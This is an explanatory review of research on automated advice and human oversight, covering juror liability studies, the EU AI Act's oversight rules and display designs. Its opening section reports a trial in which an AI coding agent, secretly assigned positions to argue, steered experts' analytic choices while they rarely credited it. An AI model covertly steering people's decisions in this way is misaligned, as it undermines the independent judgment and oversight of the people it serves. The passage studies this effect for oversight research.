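People who must justify a decision need arguments, and a system's explanation supplies them. A trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 shows how readily professionals reuse such arguments. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 people who work in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the trial as a test of the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions when an AI agent does the work.

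The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. They had to estimate how much the advice had raised the farms' productivity and then recommend whether to extend the programme or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions and the options for each.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare |
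| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels, or compare how they changed over time |
| Which farms the estimate covers | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce, or equally |
| What to recommend | End the programme, or extend it to all farms |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

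On the first four decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the agent argued against a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time, which was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four earlier positions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent may therefore influence a recommendation through choices about measurement, even if its opinion on the recommendation itself has little effect.

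Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A manager reading these explanations would have found competent reasons but little sign that any came from the agent.

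Repeating an argument does not prove that the analysts failed to think about it, because they may have repeated it after judging it to be good. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts may have had no opinion for the agent to change.

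No option was wrong, so following the agent was not overreliance in the sense used for diagnoses, and the trial does not show that anyone made a worse decision. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. If that comparison is fair, the agent was very useful for work with right and wrong answers, which may be why analysts also followed it on questions that had no right answer.

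When the researchers gave the agent no position to argue for, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams consult the same agent, their reports may agree because the agent tends to choose the same options, and readers may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started. That weakens the registration somewhat, though it could hardly explain a 72-point effect. It matters more that the agent had instructions to take a side, the data were artificial, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience in data analysis. The trial does show that a written justification is poor evidence of independent judgment, but it also did not vary accountability, so it cannot show that analysts adopted the arguments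 because they expected to have to justify themselves.

### How jurors judge following and overriding

A doctor may follow a recommendation because she expects others to blame her if she overrides it and turns out to be wrong. Suppose she cares only about blame, and that wrongly overriding the system would bring her 3 units of it, while wrongly following it would bring 2. If p is the chance that the system is wrong, her expected blame is 2p if she follows it and 3(1 − p) if she overrides it. Overriding brings less expected blame only if p is above 0.6, so she would still follow the system if she thought it slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

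For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the system recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted it more leniently than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended the unusual treatment, participants did not show similar leniency to doctors who rejected it and gave standard treatment.

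In a later experiment, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked mock jurors to consider a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, 2025). About 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the system had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Jurors were also harsher in a lung cancer case if the system had found the tumour.

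Telling jurors that half of the system's alarms were false removed most of the difference in the brain-bleed case. Only about 49% of them then sided with the patient, even though the system had been right in this case. The same figure had less effect in the lung cancer case. A radiologist who works with a system that raises many false alarms has good reason to reject some of them, but jurors may not realise this unless someone tells them.

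Jurors in these studies always knew that the patient had come to harm, and they read short descriptions on their own. Real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and many claims never reach a jury. But a doctor's fear of a lawsuit can affect her decisions even if it is inaccurate. An explanation could add to that fear, because the patient's lawyer could read out the reasons she rejected. The record for the man with the swollen ankles would show a highlighted X-ray and a paragraph in favour of antibiotics, but it would include her reasons for suspecting his heart only if she had written them down.

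### Following advice that fits a prejudice

Officials also answer for their decisions, and critics worry that they will follow algorithms too readily. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants considered whether to renew a teacher's contract and received a negative prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

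The second experiment, with 904 members of the public, also varied the teachers' apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction, from either the algorithm or the expert, when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The average rate at which participants followed predictions would not show this effect, because it depends on whom the prediction is about.

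The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, public accountability improved their decisions, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal. Civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways.

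### Laws that rely on a person who can check

Lawmakers often assume that a professional will catch a system's mistakes. The United States, for example, exempts some clinical software from medical device regulation if a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration interpreted the exemption narrowly. It warned that automation bias is more likely when software offers a single answer instead of a list of options, and when a decision is urgent. Software that gave a single specific recommendation therefore generally counted as a medical device. The January 2026 guidance relaxed this when only one option is clinically appropriate.

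This works well if the software has evaluated every reasonable option. But a program that misses heart failure in the breathless man's record would also rate antibiotics as the only appropriate treatment. A single recommendation can look most justified when the software has missed the alternative, and the main safeguard is then the doctor's independent review.

Someone who can review the basis of a recommendation may also still be unable to check whether it is right. A developer might describe the program's logic and the data behind it in plain language, but the apartment-pricing experiments showed that seeing exactly how a model works can make people worse at noticing its mistakes. The doctor would benefit more from a prompt to consider the blood test for heart strain than from that description.

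The European Union's AI Act regulates systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in medicine, recruitment and public services. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a watchlist, the article generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately.

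Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Existing data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Kupfer and colleagues point out that a person who passively approves each recommendation does not provide the oversight that such rules are meant to ensure.

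The evidence that awareness helps is mixed. Kupfer's participants checked more after learning that the system could err, but training on the two kinds of error only partly protected Skitka's students. Requiring two people to verify a match may also achieve less than it seems to, since pairs did no better than individuals in the flight task. But two people who verify a match separately are less able to leave the work to each other, as long as neither knows what the other decided.

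### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that such laws can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies then create a false sense of security, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say.

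They can also shift blame to that official. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Cummings worries that people who use a system will feel too little responsibility, while Elish worries that others will assign them too much. The same doctor may feel that the system made the diagnosis and then find that the hospital holds her alone responsible for it.

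Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. For the X-ray system, a hospital would have to test whether its own doctors reject wrong diagnoses under normal working conditions, not just have a policy that allows them to. Green does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide by themselves.

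Defenders of human oversight can reply that its success depends on the conditions. Students who were held accountable caught more of the aid's errors in Skitka's experiment, and people caught more wrong routes through large mazes when they could see the drawn route cross a wall. Article 14 also requires more of developers than many of the policies Green criticises do, because developers must build systems that people can oversee. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives. He proposes institutions that check the overseers too, for example by making decisions collectively and letting people challenge them.

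Anyone who replies this way concedes much of Green's point, since the reply relies on evidence that a particular arrangement works. The disagreement is harder to resolve when a test shows that people cannot catch a system's mistakes but still make fewer mistakes with the system than without it. Under Green's standard, that result would count against using the system with human oversight as its safeguard. But patients could be worse off if doctors went back to working unaided. In Skitka's flight task, for example, students responded correctly to more events with the fallible aid than without it.

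## Displays that show the situation or several options

In most of the experiments so far, the system recommended one answer and any explanation argued for that answer. Designers can also show the state of the patient or aircraft without recommending anything, or show more of how the system reached its recommendation. They can have the system comment only after the person has chosen, or set out the evidence for and against several answers. All of these designs leave more work to the person and can lead people away from right recommendations as well as wrong ones.

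### Showing what is happening instead of what to do

A command display shows the user what to do, while a status display shows what is happening and leaves the choice of action to the user. The difference matters when an aircraft picks up ice, which can stall either the wings or the tail. A pilot normally recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but from a tail stall by pulling back on the controls.

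In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared status and command displays in a flight simulator. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches, 16 of them with ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. The aids were right 70% of the time. The simulator reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so pilots had some evidence of their own.

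Both displays helped pilots when they were right and left them worse off than having no aid when they were wrong. Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command or when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) gives stall rates for the two displays combined. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. At those rates, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in about 39% of cases, more than without one. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without an aid, though pilots might treat a more reliable aid differently.

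A command spares the pilot from working out what to do about a diagnosis, but the pilot might notice while doing so that something is wrong. A pilot who reads "tail ice" but feels the shaking in the airframe instead of the controls has a reason to hesitate before pulling back. The command "pull back" gives the pilot no diagnosis to compare with the shaking. Even so, Bragg and colleagues think command displays may be better in emergencies such as a stall, when the pilot must react immediately. They favour status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very dangerous.

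In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing what automation can do into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A status display covers the first two stages, and a command display also covers the third. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on these stages. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These losses were greatest when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

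A status display for the breathless man of 82 might show the shadow on his X-ray, his normal temperature, his swollen ankles and the high result on his blood test for heart strain side by side, with the abnormal findings in bold and no diagnosis. The doctor would not have to search for the evidence against pneumonia. But if the software left out the blood test, nothing on the display would show that it was missing.

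Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested a similar display on clinicians who treat injured children. Thirty-five of them watched 12 simulated cases under time pressure and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no support. In others, a screen summarised the findings as a voice read them out. In a third set, the screen also showed recommendations at the end, three quarters of which were correct.

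Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support. The odds were 1.26 times as high with the summary alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two kinds of support did not differ significantly, and neither slowed the clinicians down.

This is weak evidence for recommendations, because clinicians settled on most of their answers before any recommendation appeared. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in cases that later showed a recommendation and 55% of the time in cases with only a summary, although the screens had shown the same kind of information up to then. The recommendations can't have caused that gap. Clinicians corrected a wrong answer after seeing a right recommendation only 15 times, and gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong recommendation only twice.

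*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated information from recommendations more clearly. Participants chose which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, with different amounts of extra information and with or without a recommendation. Recommendations made them faster and more accurate overall, but worse at telling whether the system's information was right. Participants examined the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but it significantly improved their choices only when they had one. Removing the recommendation may therefore make people more careful without making them more accurate.

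### Showing the system's aims, reasoning and uncertainty

Designers can also keep the recommendation and show much more of the information behind it. Human-factors researchers call this transparency, and many use a model by Jessie Chen and colleagues called situation-awareness-based agent transparency, which has three levels. The first covers the system's goals and proposed action, the second its reasoning, and the third the predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

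The first level would show the doctor that the system's goal is to identify the most likely of three causes and that it proposes antibiotics. The second level would add the findings it used and how each one counted. The third would add its prediction of how the man would respond overnight, with a range of possible outcomes. If the list of findings contained only the X-ray, the doctor could see that the system had not used the blood test.

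In 2016 Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the three levels with people who chose between two plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. A software agent recommended one of the plans and was sometimes wrong. When people saw more of the levels, they made better use of the agent's advice and trusted it more, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes similar experiments in which people became better at both accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones.

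Newer experiments by Shayne Loft's group in Australia have found a more one-sided benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students complete 200 missions each. For each mission, the students chose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The importance of these factors varied, and weather and other conditions changed the scores. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

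In half the missions, the students saw only how much weight the aid gave each factor. In the other half, they also saw bar graphs of its scores for both vehicles, with a symbol for every condition it had taken into account. When the aid did not account for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not above that vehicle's bar.

| | Less transparent display | More transparent display |
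|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

These rates imply that overall accuracy rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%. With either display, the students were more accurate than the aid. But they had already averaged about 83% in practice missions without the aid, so the less transparent version may not have helped them.

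The explanation did not also make people accept more wrong recommendations, which it would have done if it were merely persuasive. It didn't help them reject more wrong recommendations either, although the graphs contained a visible mistake whenever the recommendation was wrong.

Transparency may have helped here, when most explanations have made little difference, because the students had all the information they needed to work out the right answer. They could therefore check the aid's figures against the map, as Fok and Weld would recommend. It may also have helped that they had practised the task without the aid and learned the correct answer after each mission. Crowd workers shown a bar chart about a stranger's income usually have none of these advantages.

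The graphs also saved the students some work by adjusting each score for the weather and showing the results for both vehicles side by side. This would explain why the students became faster and accepted more right recommendations but were no better at finding mistakes, since they still had to redo the aid's calculation from the map when it was wrong. If so, the benefit came partly from having the calculations done for them and only partly from understanding the aid. Tatasciore and colleagues also compared more transparency with less, whereas most experiments on explanations compare an explanation with none.

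Transparency can also make people check recommendations less. Pilots using a program that recommended airports for emergency diversions trusted it more when it showed more of its reasoning, and they were less likely to check its recommendation or look at other airports. In another vehicle experiment, where participants had to pay to verify the advice, greater transparency led them to verify less and did not make their decisions more accurate.

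The aid's reliability also seems to matter. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Loft's group told people before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. Greater transparency helped them reject wrong recommendations when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. They may have seen little point in studying the details when the aid was usually right.

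*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and also made people depend more on the automation. Both effects can occur if the automation is usually right.

### Commenting after the person has chosen

A critiquing system waits for the person to propose an answer and then points out problems with it. One argument for this approach comes from a 1994 study of flight planning by Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy. Airline pilots rerouted flights around bad weather using one of three versions of a planning program. In the simplest version, the pilots sketched routes on a map and the program calculated the consequences, such as fuel use. Another version could also search for a route that met conditions the pilots had set. The third proposed a route on its own as soon as it detected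 a problem.

The pilots who received an automatic proposal tended to explore fewer alternatives and were more likely to accept the proposed route when it was poor, although they had the same map and sketching tools as everyone else. The proposal seems to have shaped how they saw the problem before they had studied the weather. Pilots who requested computer-generated routes could use them to explore further, so the study is not evidence against such routes in general.

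Cummings calls programs like this "brittle", meaning that they work well until a situation involves something their designers left out. The flight planner treated the weather forecast as accurate, while an experienced pilot would leave some room for the storm to move. A critiquing system is less prone to this problem because the person makes a plan before the system critiques it.

Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested such a system on blood-bank technologists in 1999. Before a transfusion, technologists may have to work out which antibodies a patient's blood contains, because the wrong donor blood could cause a dangerous reaction. They rule out antibodies one by one using a grid of test results. In the experiment, they marked their conclusions on a computer version of the grid. For one group, the program showed a message when a step broke a rule or when the final answer did not fit the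 test results. The other group used the same screen without these messages.

The technologists who received critiques made far fewer wrong identifications, and they did no worse than the others in a case that the program's knowledge did not fully cover. They could judge whether an objection made sense because they had done the analysis themselves. The program could also point to a particular square in the grid, which they could check in seconds.

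In the hospital, the doctor would enter pneumonia as her diagnosis, and the system might show a message that pneumonia does not explain the swollen ankles or the high blood test result. If she had entered heart failure, the system might show no message, or it might show one saying that the one-sided shadow counts against heart failure. That objection would be wrong in this case, but she could weigh it against what she had already found.

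A critiquing system fails when it makes the same mistake as the person. If the doctor and the X-ray system both wrongly diagnose pneumonia, the system raises no objection, and she may take this as confirmation. Critiquing also takes effort, since the person has to do the whole task and then respond to objections, some of them false. Staff who see too many false objections may start dismissing objections unread. By the time a critique appears, the person may also be more interested in defending their answer than in testing it, as Tetlock's students were after committing to an opinion.

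### Evidence for and against each answer

Psychologists knew long before these systems existed that looking for contrary reasons can improve judgment. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions and had some of them write reasons for or against their answers. Those who wrote a reason against their answer became less overconfident. Writing a reason in favour made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of one.

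Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a similar instruction in 1984. Students with strong views on the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. They usually found fault with whichever study contradicted them. Asking them to be as fair as a judge did not help. But the bias disappeared when the researchers asked them to consider whether they would have rated each study the same way if its results had been the opposite. This became known as the "consider the opposite" strategy.

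However, considering more alternatives isn't always better. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list ways a past event could have turned out differently. People who had to list ten found it so hard that the actual outcome seemed more inevitable. A display that supplies contrary evidence would avoid this difficulty, although people may think less about evidence they did not have to find.

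*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes building decision-support systems on this principle. It imagines two advisers: Bluster, who gives an answer and defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, as often as you like, without recommending an answer. When Miller described them in a talk, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster. The audience's preference isn't strong evidence that Prudence leads to better decisions, especially since people often dislike designs that make them think harder.

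Miller calls his proposal evaluative AI. The system first removes unlikely answers, and the person then chooses which of the others to examine. In his mock-up for skin cancer, the system narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the evidence for it (colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that produces this kind of evidence from skin images.

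His proposal also draws on a study in which Jenny Rudolph observed trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. The best trainees quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. This supports showing the evidence against an answer more than it supports displaying every possible answer equally.

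The evidence needs some measure of strength. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence, which compares how common a finding is when an answer is true with how common it is when the answer is false:

weight of evidence = log (chance of the finding if the answer is true ÷ chance of the finding if it is false)

A positive weight supports the answer and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose heart failure, pneumonia and obstructive lung disease are equally likely, and swollen ankles occur in 60% of patients with heart failure and 15% of patients with each of the others. Swollen ankles are four times as common with heart failure as without it, so their weight for heart failure is ln 4 = 1.39. They occur in 15% of patients with pneumonia and an average of 37.5% of those without it, so their weight for pneumonia is ln 0.4 = −0.92.

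The doctor would see that the shadow counts for pneumonia, while the swollen ankles, normal temperature and blood test count against it. For heart failure, most of these findings would count the opposite way. She would still have to notice if two findings were the same piece of evidence, because the model that Le and colleagues used adds the weights as if the findings were independent. Swollen ankles and recent weight gain caused by the same fluid would therefore be counted twice.

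Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 lay people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence about that answer, another saw only this evidence, and a third saw the evidence about all three price levels but no answer.

| What people saw | Matched the model when it was wrong | Differed from it when it was right |
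|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, recommendation hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Removing the recommendation seems to explain the whole drop in overreliance, because people who saw evidence about only one price matched the model's mistakes about as often as those who saw evidence about all three. The extra evidence mainly helped people reach the model's answer when it was right. All three groups took about 18 minutes.

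The approach can fail, as it did for one house that had sold for a high price. All the evidence supported a medium price, there was strong evidence against a high one, and everyone who saw this evidence chose medium. If a model has learned something false, its evidence will be misleading whether or not it makes a recommendation. The correct answer, such as a diagnosis of a blood clot in the lungs, may also be missing from the options.

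A contrastive explanation is a compromise that keeps the recommendation but compares it with one alternative. For the man with swollen ankles, the explanation might be that heart failure would also account for his breathlessness, but a shadow on only one side is more typical of pneumonia. Miller considers such explanations persuasive because they always favour the system's answer.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared contrastive explanations with ordinary one-sided ones. In the experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. The contrastive explanations described why the recommended exercise was better than the one a lay person was predicted to choose. For example, one might compare pilates with resistance training for someone who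 wanted to become more flexible.

When people later worked without help, those who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% of answers correct, compared with 39% for those who had seen one-sided explanations and 32% for those who had never had the system's help. But while using the system, the contrastive group was no more accurate than the one-sided group (56% compared with 58%), and both groups followed 58% of the wrong recommendations. Asking people for their own choice first and then comparing it with the system's did not make them follow fewer wrong recommendations either.

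The experiment made it hard to spot a mistake from the contrast, because when the system was wrong, the alternative was also wrong and usually a worse choice. Comparing pneumonia with bronchitis would do little for a man with heart failure. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the alternative were right, but a system that has missed the right answer can't be relied on to offer it for comparison.

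### When the system is nearly always right

The main objection to all these designs is that they make people do work that a good system could do better. If the system's recommendations are nearly always right, considering alternatives takes time and gives people more chances to reject a correct one.

Le and colleagues found that showing people evidence about all three possible prices, instead of the usual recommendation and its evidence, reduced agreement with the system's wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and with its right answers by 6.6 points. If these reductions were the same for more accurate systems, showing evidence about all three prices would improve overall accuracy only when the system was right less than about 76% of the time. That figure is an upper limit, because people who reject one wrong answer can still choose the other.

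With a system that is right in 95 of 100 cases, people would avoid about one more wrong recommendation and reject about six more right ones. The change would be worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation were at least six times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may be true of a missed heart attack, but is unlikely for most routine decisions.

The effect on decision time is less certain. Neither Le's participants nor Mastrianni's clinicians took longer, but they had only two or three answers to consider for each decision. A patient with chest pain may have a dozen possible diagnoses, and reading the evidence on each would take a while. Miller accepts that his approach will probably demand more mental effort, and he recommends it only for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) warns that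 decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier to use.

People may not consider all the options they are shown. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists saw a list of five diagnoses, and when the first one was wrong, they still accepted it most of the time. A ranked list can work much like a single recommendation, so a designer who wants doctors to compare the options may have to leave out the ranking.

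A system's average accuracy can also be a poor guide to which design to use. A pneumonia model that is right for 95% of patients overall might be right for only 60% of those over 80 with heart disease. If the hospital knows this from its own records, it could keep the simple recommendation for most patients and, for that group, show the evidence on each diagnosis.

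## Delays, questions and confidence figures that prompt checking

A hospital that keeps the single recommendation can still change when it appears and what the doctor must do before accepting it. The system might prompt her to enter her own diagnosis first, make her wait half a minute or show a confidence figure. Most of these designs, unlike the displays without a single recommendation, add no evidence about the patient, so they can help only by getting the doctor to use the evidence she already has.

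### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to automated advice because they suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead follow a system based on a general impression of how good it is.

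In their experiment, 199 lay people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates, and a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated system chose the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrate saving and similarity in flavour for four substitutes. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so people could find the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

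The researchers tested three forcing designs:

- Answer first: people made their own choice, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Wait: the advice appeared after 30 seconds, during which a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- Ask: people saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

For comparison, some people saw the advice and explanation immediately, and others had no system.

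| | No system | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the system's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, and they did not differ significantly. For the complete decision, which included the substitute, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

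Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must also have made people miss some right answers. The figures imply that when the system was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. At those rates, forcing would reduce overall accuracy with any system that is right more than about 79% of the time. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that forcing suits less accurate systems, or decisions in which following a wrong recommendation is especially harmful.

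People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were less keen to use them, but those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system less did better when it was wrong.

### Who benefits from being made to think

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among people who scored high and from 50% to 37% among those who scored low, though the second drop was not statistically significant. They conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think hard, and may widen the gap between them and others.

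The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because an effect can be significant in one group but not another even when the two effects don't differ significantly. When the system was wrong, forcing raised the share who removed the right ingredient by 21 percentage points in the high group and 17 in the low group. The groups differed more clearly on the complete decision, where only the high group improved significantly. The high group also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the low group rated them about the same.

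Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a similar pattern among 1,000 students who used ChatGPT. Their general willingness to think hard mattered more than their desire to check whether a particular claim was accurate. The article suggests that forcing may be more acceptable in high-stakes work because of the kind of people who do that work. This remains a guess, since the meal experiment included no doctors or pilots.

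Partial explanations are a gentler form of forcing. The system gives part of its reasoning and leaves the user to work out the rest. For the breathless man, it might point out the shadow and the high result on the blood test for heart strain without connecting either to a diagnosis. Sander de Jong and colleagues found in 2025 that partial explanations reduced overreliance. De Jong writes in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) that need for cognition made a similar difference in that study.

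Even without forcing, an explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes checking easy enough, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found with mazes.

### Answering before or after the advice

The answer-first design is the easiest to introduce in a hospital. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Who Goes First?* by asking 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. A system gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the system's output straight away, while the other eight gave their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the output.

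Radiologists who saw the output straight away reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The difference came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%, perhaps because radiologists looked more carefully when more was at stake.

Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% with immediate advice and 90% with an answer first. For findings on which experts usually agree, the figures were:

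| | Accuracy when the system was right | Accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Answer first | 94% | 66% |

Answering first seems to have made the radiologists more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. But the groups were small, and the researchers used a looser standard of statistical significance than usual.

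Radiologists who answered first changed their answers in only about 5% of the cases where the system disagreed. They often had good reason to ignore the system's flags, since only 52% were correct. But the system was still more accurate than the radiologists overall, so they probably missed some useful corrections.

When radiologists saw a critical finding that the system had not flagged, those given immediate advice said they would ask a colleague 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had answered first. Disagreement with the system seems to have prompted more checking when radiologists learned of it before making up their minds. The rates varied widely between individuals, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

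Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image, so answering first did not take longer. But the answer-first group felt that the system sped them up less, and found it useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. The radiologists had only one image per dog and no medical history, and their answers did not affect any animal's treatment.

### Where a summary appears

Order also matters when a system summarises the evidence instead of recommending an answer. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 lay people to rate four products sold on Amazon. Each person read the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative.

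A summary moved people's opinions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale if it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 if it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. People also seemed unaware of some of the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it moved their opinions more than the reviews did in about 28%.

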